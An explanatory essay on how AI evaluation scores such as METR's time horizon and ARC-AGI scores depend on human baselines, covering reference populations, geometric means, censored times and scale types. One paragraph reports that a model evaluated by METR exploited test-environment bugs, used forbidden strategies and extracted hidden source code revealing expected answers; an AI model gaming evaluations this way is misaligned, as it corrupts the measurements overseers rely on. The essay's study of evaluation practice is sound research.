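# How AI evaluation scores get their units when the measurement depends on variable human or model responses

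## Measuring AI in units that depend on human responses

Some AI evaluation scores need only a count, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right, but many of the most quoted ones use a unit that comes from people. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reports ability in hours of human work. Chatbot leaderboards rank models by the votes of users who compare two answers. Other tests rely on marks from a human or AI grader, and some safety studies measure how much better novices do at a task with an AI's help than without it. All of these units depend partly on responses (times, votes, marks, or passes and fails) that differ from one person or model to the next.

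In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model a 50% time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Those hours measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, defines the horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. METR first works out how long each task takes a skilled person and uses that time as the task's length. It then finds the length at which it predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The calculation doesn't use the model's own running time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon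 may finish a 12-hour task in a few hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also combines human hours with success rates, but it fixes the hours and reports the success rate. On research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The October figures roughly suggest that those agents succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours, far below the twelve hours that METR reported for a model from early in the year. This gap is not evidence that OpenAI's agents are worse, because the two measurements use different tasks, different sources for the human hours and different definitions of success.

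### The choices inside the unit

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) break an evaluation into parts, including the task, the system under test, the evaluator who judges its output, the metric, and a baseline for comparison. They treat the baseline as separate from the score, whereas a unit based on human responses has the baseline built in. Anyone defining such a unit has to choose the tasks, the people, the response to record, the statistic that summarizes the responses, and the level of success that counts.

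METR based the 12-hour figure on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon depends heavily on which tasks are used. In a January note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) reported that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR has since revised the suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds some more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

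The people whose responses define a unit are its reference population. METR's are contractors with an average of about five years' experience in their field, who start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. It records how long the contractors take, using only successful attempts, and records whether the AI passes or fails. One task in the November update uses a quite different human response. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

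METR combines several people's times into one using the geometric mean (explained below) and defines the horizon at a 50% success rate. Had it chosen 80%, the same model with the same results would have a horizon of about 70 minutes. Evaluators must also decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on its standard agent set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

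### Two precedents: light and drugs

Units that depend on human responses are much older than AI. Physicists measure the power of a lamp's light in watts, but the human eye responds strongly to green light and weakly to deep red or violet, and its sensitivity varies from person to person. In 1924 the International Commission on Illumination dealt with this by adopting a single table of sensitivities, averaged from laboratory tests on many people, to serve as a standard observer. Under this standard, one watt of green light at a wavelength of 555 nanometres counts as 683 lumens, and one watt of orange-red light at 610 nanometres counts as about half that. A lamp's rating in lumens is therefore the same for every buyer, including those whose eyes differ from the table.

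Pharmacologists used to describe a poison by the smallest dose that kills, but this figure varied between batches of animals because some animals are hardier than others. In 1927 the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed reporting the dose that kills half the animals. The potency of a medicine can be measured the same way, as the dose at which half the subjects respond.

The 50% time horizon is designed like a drug test, with task length in place of dose and a pass in place of a cure. The horizon is the task length at which half the attempts succeed. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that turns any number into a probability, such as 0 into 50%, 1 into 73% and 2 into 88%. The input is the logarithm of the horizon minus the logarithm of the task length, multiplied by a slope that METR fits for each model. The curve is steepest at 50%, so a small error in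 the success rate changes the estimated horizon least there. At 99% the curve is about 25 times flatter, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, more than its whole suite held in March.

The time horizon differs from drug testing in how the dose is measured. A chemist weighs a drug on a balance, so the dose in milligrams doesn't depend on the patient. Task length, which corresponds to the dose, is based on how long people take to do the task. The time horizon therefore also needs a settled reference population, like the standard observer, but it has only the contractors METR hired.

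### What "better", "10 points better" and "twice as good" require

A number supports only some of the claims people make with it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning, and Perrier (2025) applies his scheme to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. A leaderboard rank is ordinal, so any change to the numbers that preserves their order preserves all the information. A rank therefore supports the claim that one model is better than another, but not a claim about how much better.

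On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. Perrier's example is a capability score from item response theory, a family of models that uses the pattern of passes and failures to place test-takers and test items on one scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is such a score, and the research group is free to choose its zero and step size. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that GPT-5's score on the index went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. If one accepts the model behind the index, it makes sense to say that one AI system is ten points better than another, but not that it is twice as good, just as 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

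Saying that one quantity is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. The energy used to train a model is measured on such a scale. If one training run uses twice as much energy as another, that ratio is the same in joules and kilowatt-hours.

Hours of human work also form a ratio scale, so a 12-hour task is twice as long as a 6-hour task, but a model with a 12-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a 6-hour horizon. Lewis notes that the horizon went from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to hours, that single release would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Lewis concludes that we can fairly safely infer the order of the models' capabilities from their scores, but not the size of the gaps. This seems right for capability in general.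 The ratio does hold for the narrower claim about how long a task can get before the model's chance of success drops to 50%, though METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

### Variation between people, attempts and tasks

Programmers given the same task take times that differ by large factors. METR models this variation as lognormal noise, which multiplies a task's "true" length instead of adding to it, so the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. If a task's true length is two hours, about 80% of attempts would take between 40 minutes and six hours.

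This is the reason for using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiplicative factors. It is the *n*th root of the product of *n* people's times. For two people who need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the arithmetic mean is two and a half. Using the geometric mean of four people's times instead of one person's time reduces the factor of three to about 1.7.

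The spread between people also includes some variation within each person, who might have been quicker on a better day. Researchers cannot easily separate the two, because someone who has solved a task once knows the answer. An AI model can repeat a task with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. METR typically runs each model on each task eight times, which shows how much its results vary between attempts.

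Tasks that take people the same time can also differ in how hard they are for a model. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If all the variation were between attempts at the same task, GPT-5 would have passed each task about half the time. Success at the horizon therefore depends mostly on which task is chosen, and running the model again will not help on a task it always fails.

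### Error and choice of standard

Error is the part of a score's uncertainty that shrinks as evaluators gather more data. Statisticians usually express it as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would produce intervals containing the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. METR calculates its intervals with the bootstrap. A program builds a simulated dataset by drawing existing results at random, putting each one back after drawing it, and then recalculates the horizon. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated horizons form the interval. In January, METR quoted an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

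METR's program draws families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, so the interval covers variation between tasks and between a model's attempts. It leaves out the noise in the human times, as METR acknowledges in its March analysis. Adding tasks narrows the interval. In January, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). Measuring more human times would also help, since METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

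More data cannot settle which standard to use, such as whether to average people's times with the arithmetic or the geometric mean. METR says that using the arithmetic mean would make its average baseline times about 25% longer. Timing more people would make both means more precise, but it would not close the gap between them and could widen it. With lognormal noise of the size METR estimated, the arithmetic mean of a very large group would be about 36% above the geometric mean. Either can be appropriate, since the arithmetic mean suits an employer who pays for everyone's hours, including those of slow workers, while the geometric mean is closer to a typical worker's time.

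The horizon also depends on which people are timed. Top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, so the same model would get a shorter horizon. METR leaves out attempts that people abandon, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Treating an attempt abandoned after five hours as evidence that the task takes longer than five hours would push task lengths up. METR calls these decisions judgement calls and says that consistency mattered most.

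Photometry also bases its unit on a fixed table of human responses. Later experiments showed that the 1924 table understates the eye's sensitivity to blue and violet light, and in 1988 the commission adopted a corrected curve as a supplement. The lumen is still defined by the old table. More data showed that the table describes human eyes inaccurately, but the definition of the unit stays the same until somebody decides to change it.

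### The case for a measurement theory of AI

Perrier thinks AI evaluation as a whole lacks this kind of discipline, and describes it as a field of "largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". He proposes a formal theory based on the representational theory of measurement, which sets out what must be true of things before numbers can represent them. His theory also draws on measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability, and combines metrology (the science of units and calibration) with psychometrics (the inference of hidden traits from test results). He hopes this would let regulators and engineers compare systems across studies and use older safety fields' risk calculations, which require variables of a known scale type.

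The representational part has testable consequences. Models can be placed on a single scale of capability only if the relation "at least as capable as" is complete (any two models can be compared) and transitive (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C). Perrier concedes that AI systems may not meet these conditions. When one model is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, no single scale may fit them, and he allows that partial or multidimensional orderings may be needed instead.

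His paper is an extended abstract that sketches a programme, and nobody can judge the programme's worth until someone carries it out. Lewis is more pessimistic. He suggests that AI may still lack a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature, and that it might be better to claim less for "AI capability" in the meantime. The two positions are compatible, since stating a score's scale type is useful even when the scale is ordinal. But a theory cannot settle whether METR should time freelance contractors or an AI company's engineers, and can only require METR to state which group it timed.

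## Choosing the people who set the standard

A claim that an AI system performs at "human level" means little until the evaluator says which humans, because a model can score above one human standard and far below another on the same tasks. Evaluators mostly choose among five standards: the average person who took the test, the best or second-best performer on a small panel, skilled professionals, the top specialists in a field, and the whole adult population.

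The average test-taker's score is easy to measure and close to what most people mean by "human level", but it depends on who takes the test. The best score in a panel shows whether people can do a task at all. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten online participants who tried each puzzle solved it within three attempts.

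A figure that high doesn't require able individuals. If each person had a 35% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of the others, at least one of ten people would solve it about 99% of the time (1 − 0.65¹⁰). With two people, that falls to 58%, so the standard depends partly on the size of the panel. Requiring a second solver gives some protection against lucky guesses.

Skilled professionals are a suitable standard for questions about work, because employers want to know whether AI can do what they now pay people to do. They are also the only practical choice when difficult tasks are measured by how long people take to complete them. Most adults would never finish writing a program for a graphics chip, so they would have no completion time to record.

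Top specialists are a suitable comparison group for claims that a model exceeds what anyone can do, or that it would add to an expert's knowledge. They are scarce, and a model could score higher than they do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average of domain experts at about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Using the whole population as the standard has the advantage that its membership doesn't depend on who did the recruiting, but nobody has tested the whole population.

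### METR's professionals

Most of METR's contractors attended universities ranked in the world's top 100, and METR says that those attempting software tasks have more experience than those attempting machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It pays them bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other people in the human baseline.

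At least in the original suite, both the people and the rules they worked under varied by task. METR threw out attempts in which contractors used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed such tools on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems with eight hours for each. METR's own employees supplied the times for the 66 shortest tasks, which take a few seconds. They used a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions.

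The contractors are unfamiliar with the project, so tasks take them longer, but METR thinks they are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes them faster.

METR used five issues from one of its own code repositories to test how unfamiliarity affects completion time. The repository's maintainers fixed some of them, outside contractors attempted the same ones, and maintainers graded the results. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Fixing a broken plotting script took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On a harder statistical issue, the times were 20 and 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. Contractors had to look up tools and techniques that the maintainers used every day.

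Three AI models also attempted the issues, and the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. One issue, which required only simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and no model completed it in about 30 runs. METR concludes that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of somebody with little context. The evidence is thin, since METR had times from both groups for only four tasks.

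Such a difference could change a model's horizon a lot, because METR's formula scales the horizon in proportion to the task lengths. If people five to 18 times faster had set all the lengths, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours instead of 12 hours. The real change would probably be smaller, because METR designed its main tasks to need little context, whereas the repository issues came from everyday work.

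Using a different group of people can also change some task lengths more than others. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. For issues rated at under 15 minutes, METR took 3.9 minutes as the typical length. Its contractors tried four of these and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. On two issues rated at one to four hours, the contractors' times roughly matched the estimates.

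Assigning shorter times to easy tasks lowers the time horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes progress look faster. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR says the annotators' low time estimates may explain the difference. If so, the measured rate of progress depends partly on whose completion times the evaluator uses.

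### ARC-AGI-2: the average person and the panel

The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC puzzles, relies on members of the public to set the human standard. For the first version, ARC-AGI-1, its evidence of human performance on the private tasks came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. For the second, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025, *ARC-AGI-2*) recruited 407 people and paid each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved.

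Participants succeeded in 62% of their attempts, counting puzzles that the foundation later dropped. For the final benchmark, Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 66% when they count every attempted test grid equally, and 75% when they group the results by task. The average person's score therefore has at least three possible values. Every task was solved by at least two people.

That last fact results from how the foundation selected tasks. It kept a task only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two tries. Between two and ten people attempted each task, so "solved by at least two" can describe a task that everyone solved or one that most people failed. No one took the whole test, and the average participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 grids.

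A model that scores 75% on ARC-AGI-2 does about as well as the average tester, while a score of 100% matches what the testers achieved collectively. Comparing a model with the average tester is better for claims about ordinary people. Comparing it with the whole group is useful for showing that a task is fair, because the model's failure can't then be explained by the puzzle being impossible.

Chollet and colleagues found that performance varied a lot between people but had no clear relationship with occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or self-reported aptitude for puzzles, so recruiting a different mix of occupations might have made little difference. Prior knowledge matters much more on METR's tasks, where knowing the code can save a person more than an hour.

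### ARC-AGI-3: a score measured in human actions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games that come with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 486 people came to a testing centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed all its levels the first time they played it. Participants tried 414 candidate games, and the final benchmark has 135.

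Here the human results go directly into the score. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The baseline is the middle person's result. If the number of people is even, the foundation uses the result of whichever of the two middle people took more actions. With four or five finishers, the baseline is therefore the third-best result.

If that person took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. An AI that doesn't finish the level scores 0. The cap prevents a shortcut on one level from dominating the overall result.

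The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent on this last point. The printed equation squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026) uses the official scoring program and gives the rule as min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²), which matches the text. The two versions differ only when an AI beats the human baseline.

The foundation weights each level by its number when combining them. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that finishes the first three levels at the human baseline gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it gets 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

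Squaring makes the choice of people matter more. If the foundation had used the best player on each level, and that player needed half as many actions as the middle one, an AI below the cap would get a quarter of its current score on that level. The baseline also includes only people who completed the level, so the average participant would score below 100%, the score that stands for human performance.

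The testers' pay could matter too. They received a fixed fee and $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using few actions. Such a bonus might have lowered *h*, and therefore every AI's score. The AI models are likewise instructed to win, and their prompt doesn't mention the number of actions.

According to the foundation's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch in March 2026, 0.50%. A model could get that score by matching the human baseline on the first level of about one game in 13 and completing nothing else. The March version of the paper gave the best score as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation doesn't explain this change. The revised table lists Gemini at 0.40%, but all its scores are multiples of 0.1%, so this may be the same result after rounding, which would leave only Opus 4.6's place in the table unexplained.

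### A scale based on the world population

Romero and colleagues want to replace such local standards with a single one. They criticize comparisons with whichever graduate students or crowd workers were easy to recruit, and they also consider METR's sample very specific. On their scale, if a share *p* of the world's population would succeed at a task, its difficulty level is −log_B(*p*), where B is the base of the scale. With base 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3.

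Nobody has given these tasks to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from published results for narrower groups. They use text-only questions from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils in grades 4 and 8
- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study
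- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions for language models that also comes with human results

They then give a language model a question, its correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and ask it to estimate the success rate in the world population, taking into account differences such as age, schooling and language. Survey researchers make a similar adjustment when they reweight a sample to match a country's mix of ages or regions, but they need measured results for each subgroup, while this method relies on the language model's general knowledge instead.

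Romero and colleagues could check the method only where they already knew the true success rate. They gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone in the dataset. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's rate was used unadjusted.

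They did much worse on TIMSS, where the errors were 12 to 16 points. Predicted and true success rates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the adjustment made the estimates worse at tracking which questions people find hard. Romero and colleagues expect better models and data to close this gap, but they acknowledge that the errors grow with cultural distance. TIMSS covers dozens of countries, so it is the closer of the two to the task of extrapolating to the whole world.

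The check was also easier than the real task, because the members of each subgroup remained in the full group that the models had to predict. In the real task, most of the world's population is absent from all five sources. The test questions are also public, so the language models may have been trained on some of them, and perhaps on the published results.

The second part of the work concerns the size of the steps between levels in ADeLe, an existing system that rates from 0 to 5 how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Each extra level is supposed to make success about ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues compared the levels with their estimates for the world population and got very different factors: about 32 for volume (the amount of material in a task), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension and for spatial reasoning.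 After adjusting for these differences, they found that current AI systems stand higher relative to humans in knowledge than in the other dimensions.

A factor of 1 means that moving up a level doesn't change how many people succeed, so the comprehension levels can't yet serve as a measurement scale. For social reasoning, the levels meant to be harder came out easier, which the authors attribute to a shortage of examples. A language model also assigned the levels, so both sides of the comparison come partly from language models. The proposal is a reasonable answer to the problem of convenience samples, but for now its "world population" figures are estimates, and the TIMSS results are a good reason not to quote them as measurements.

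### Size, recruitment, pay and tools

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) observed that machine learning had no agreed method for measuring people when comparing them with algorithms. More recent guidance concentrates on disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, developed with 23 experts, for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe the people, how it recruited them and how it elicited their performance. It should also report their results and list the differences between their test and the AI's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or infeasible and offer another comparison.

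McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have claimed results "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Their standard would expose that omission, but it covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it by fully describing a bad baseline.

The number of people needed depends on the claim. For a single task with a pass rate near 50%, ten people give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and fifty people about 14. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games where players' interests partly conflict, used 50 people from a crowdsourcing platform, who each played all 24 games with the same interface and rules as the AI models. The paper rightly describes them as a convenience sample that doesn't estimate the preferences of a population.

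*PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI personas answer questions consistently, used a stopping rule instead. Its researchers recruited people in five waves and stopped at 63, when the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave to the next. This rule can miss large differences between new and earlier participants, because each test compared the enlarged group with the smaller group it already contained. If the last ten people had differed from the first 53 by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.16 standard deviations, less than half of what the test needs to detect a difference. The researchers also found participants through other participants, and the sample leaned towards Koreans. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the average steadier but would not correct this skew.

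Pay affects how hard people try. *ChatBench* (2025) reports two pilots of a study in which people answered mathematics questions, some of them with an AI's help. Only the second pilot paid people for correct answers. Average accuracy was higher with the incentive in 19 of 27 comparisons, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if pay made no difference. The paper describes the improvement as small.

Incentives can also encourage people to abandon hard tasks. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, a few participants rushed through many games and gave up on the harder ones to look for easy wins, and the foundation excluded their sessions. METR's contractors could sometimes earn more by giving up early on a hard task and starting another.

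Equal tools are hard to define when one test-taker is a person and the other a program. The foundation gives AI models on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard no special software because its human testers also had no preparation or tools. A program that researchers at Duke University built to manage Opus 4.6's interaction with the games raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's warning that differences in how researchers administer a task to people and machines can hide what either can do. Identical conditions are therefore not always fair, and the evaluator has to decide which differences to allow.

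### Questions to answer before recruiting

1. What claim should the score support: that the AI matches an ordinary person, a worker somebody would hire, or the best that people can do?
2. Can the chosen people finish the tasks? If most of them can't, completion times will describe an unusual minority.
3. How much will they know about the project or type of puzzle beforehand, and will the AI know as much?
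4. How many people will attempt each task, and will the standard be their average, the middle finisher or the best?
5. Does the pay reward the same thing as the score, whether that is success, speed or few actions?
6. Which tools may people use, including AI, and how long may they take?
7. Will the evaluator drop tasks that too few people solve, and how will it report the human success rate on the tasks it dropped?
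8. Which people are missing from the sample, and would their results change the claim?

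## Working out how long a task takes a person

In one of METR's tasks, a programmer has to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. METR lists the task's length as 56 minutes. A single figure like this has to summarize attempts by several people who worked at different speeds, some of whom may have failed. For some tasks, the figure is an estimate because nobody attempted them.

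### From an attempt to a time

Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, its collection of 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, reuses part of HCAST and describes how METR got the human times. In all, 140 skilled people made 563 attempts, about three per task. Each person connected remotely to a computer set up like the AI agent's and worked from the task's instructions.

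A scoring program then checks the result. Most HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, but some have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, and for these METR sets a target. For example, the target in one task of about eight hours is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR uses the same target to decide which human attempts count towards the task's length and which AI attempts pass. Raising the target would therefore make the task longer as well as harder, because the people who reached it would need more time.

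METR treats the seven RE-Bench research problems differently. It sets their length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of those runs would fail the standard METR applies to the AI.

For the other tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody succeeded, it uses a forecast from the person who created the task.

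### Averaging the successful times

Suppose four people try a task. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after eight. METR excludes the fourth person and takes the geometric mean of the other three times, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, so the task's length is 2 hours. The arithmetic mean of those times is 2.3 hours.

The difference grows when one person is very slow. If the slowest of the three had needed 16 hours instead of four, the geometric mean would be 3.2 hours and the arithmetic mean 6.3.

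The increase of about 25% that METR expects from using arithmetic means is close to what one would expect from the number of people who completed each task. The original suite had 286 successful attempts on about 82 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, or about 3.5 per task. If times are lognormal and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.78, about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median, which is close to METR's own estimate of three. With this spread, the arithmetic mean of three people's times is on average 22% above the geometric mean, and with four people it is 26% above.

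### The person who gave up

The fourth person's eight hours are still informative, because the task evidently takes some people longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that they know the time exceeds a certain value but not by how much. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can combine censored times with complete ones.

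In the example, three people finish at one, two and four hours, and one is still unfinished at eight. The method finds the median time that makes these four results most probable. With a spread of 0.78, that median is about 3.1 hours. The calculation in effect gives the fourth person a time of 11.7 hours, the geometric mean for people who take more than eight hours. The geometric mean of 1, 2, 4 and 11.7 is 3.1.

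The estimate doesn't depend much on the assumed spread. It is 3.0 hours with a spread of 0.5 and 3.2 hours with a spread of 1. It depends more on when the fourth person stopped. If they had left after one hour, the estimate would be only 2.2 hours, because nearly everyone is still working at that point.

Including the failure therefore increases the estimated length of this task by 55%, compared with 17% for switching to the arithmetic mean. METR leaves failures out anyway because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

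Survival analysis can handle some failures more easily than others. It can include a contractor who leaves after an hour because another task pays better, as long as the decision to stop is unrelated to how much more time the person needed. Wrong answers are harder to handle. Someone who misreads the instructions and submits a faulty program after three hours has not shown that the task takes longer than three hours. Someone who lacks a necessary skill might never finish, but the lognormal model assumes that everybody finishes eventually. To use the failures properly, METR would have to sort them by cause, and its results would then depend on how it sorted them.

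The objection to dropping failed attempts is that it lowers the time estimates for hard tasks more than for easy ones. On the shortest tasks, which take a few seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded (95%), so dropping the failures hardly changes the estimates. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded (51%).

To get a rough idea of how large the effect could be, suppose that everyone stops after eight hours, finished or not, and that times again have a spread of 0.78.

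| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Length recorded from successes only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

The longest task here takes eight times as long as the shortest, but their recorded lengths differ by less than a factor of three. Real contractors stop at different points, so METR's lengths won't follow this table, but they will still be biased downward whenever slow people are less likely to finish. This would make the horizons of strong models too short, since a model that passes a 16-hour task would get credit for a 5-hour one.

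*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes another use for human failures, which is to compare the AI's success rate with the human rate at each task length. METR's horizon requires the same success rate from the AI, such as 50%, at every length, although people also fail more often on long tasks. Using the human comparison, the post forecasts that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. It reports that METR has given these human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. The post argues that even imperfect human data reflect progress towards human-level ability better than a fixed target does.

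It is unfair to expect an AI to score 100% when half the professionals failed. But METR's concern about incentives is more serious for comparing success rates than for estimating task lengths. If many people left long tasks because other work paid better, an AI could match the human success rate and still do worse than those people could have done. Researchers could test this by paying a new group well enough to stay and measuring how much the success rate rises.

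### The longest tasks

Humans had completed most of METR's short tasks but only a minority of the long ones, so Newsroom America's description of the tasks as ones "that humans had also completed" is only partly right. The original suite used researchers' estimates instead of measured times for 21 HCAST tasks. Among tasks of eight hours or more, the share with measured human times fell from 43% (6 of 14) in that suite to 16% (5 of 31) in the January 2026 revision.

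The estimates can also change. In the same revision, METR updated the human time for 26 of the tasks it kept, and for half of these it also changed the task's definition.

The obvious obstacle to measuring more of them is the human time required. METR's original human baseline took 2,529 hours. Timing three successful attempts at each of the 26 unmeasured long tasks would take at least 624 hours. If half the attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total would be about 1,250 hours, or about half the original baseline.

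In METR's January note on the metric's limits, one of the time horizon's main authors argues that the shortage of measured human times has little effect on the long-run trend. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. But he also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

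Cunningham's point seems to matter more as models improve. For a model with a horizon of a few minutes, the tasks that determine its score are short enough to time people doing them. METR estimated most of the task lengths in the range around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, so that figure depends heavily on the estimators' judgement.

METR's November 2026 suite (TH2) extends further into this range. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, and Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix to the update. The times for the longest tasks are therefore probably based at least partly on estimates.

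The lengths of the longest tasks probably can't be based on timed attempts alone. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so three successful attempts at a single month-long task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of the whole original baseline. Someone would also have to keep the conditions equal for a month, including access to AI tools. Estimates are a reasonable choice for such tasks, but any error that the estimators share carries over into the horizon. If they estimated all the longest tasks at twice their real length, a model that passes half of those tasks could get a horizon roughly twice as long as it should be. The bootstrap intervals wouldn't reflect this error, because resampling the tasks reuses the same wrong lengths.

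### Estimates by researchers

A task's creator understands the task better than anyone and can estimate its length in minutes. But the creator already knows the solution and may underestimate how long a newcomer would spend looking for it.

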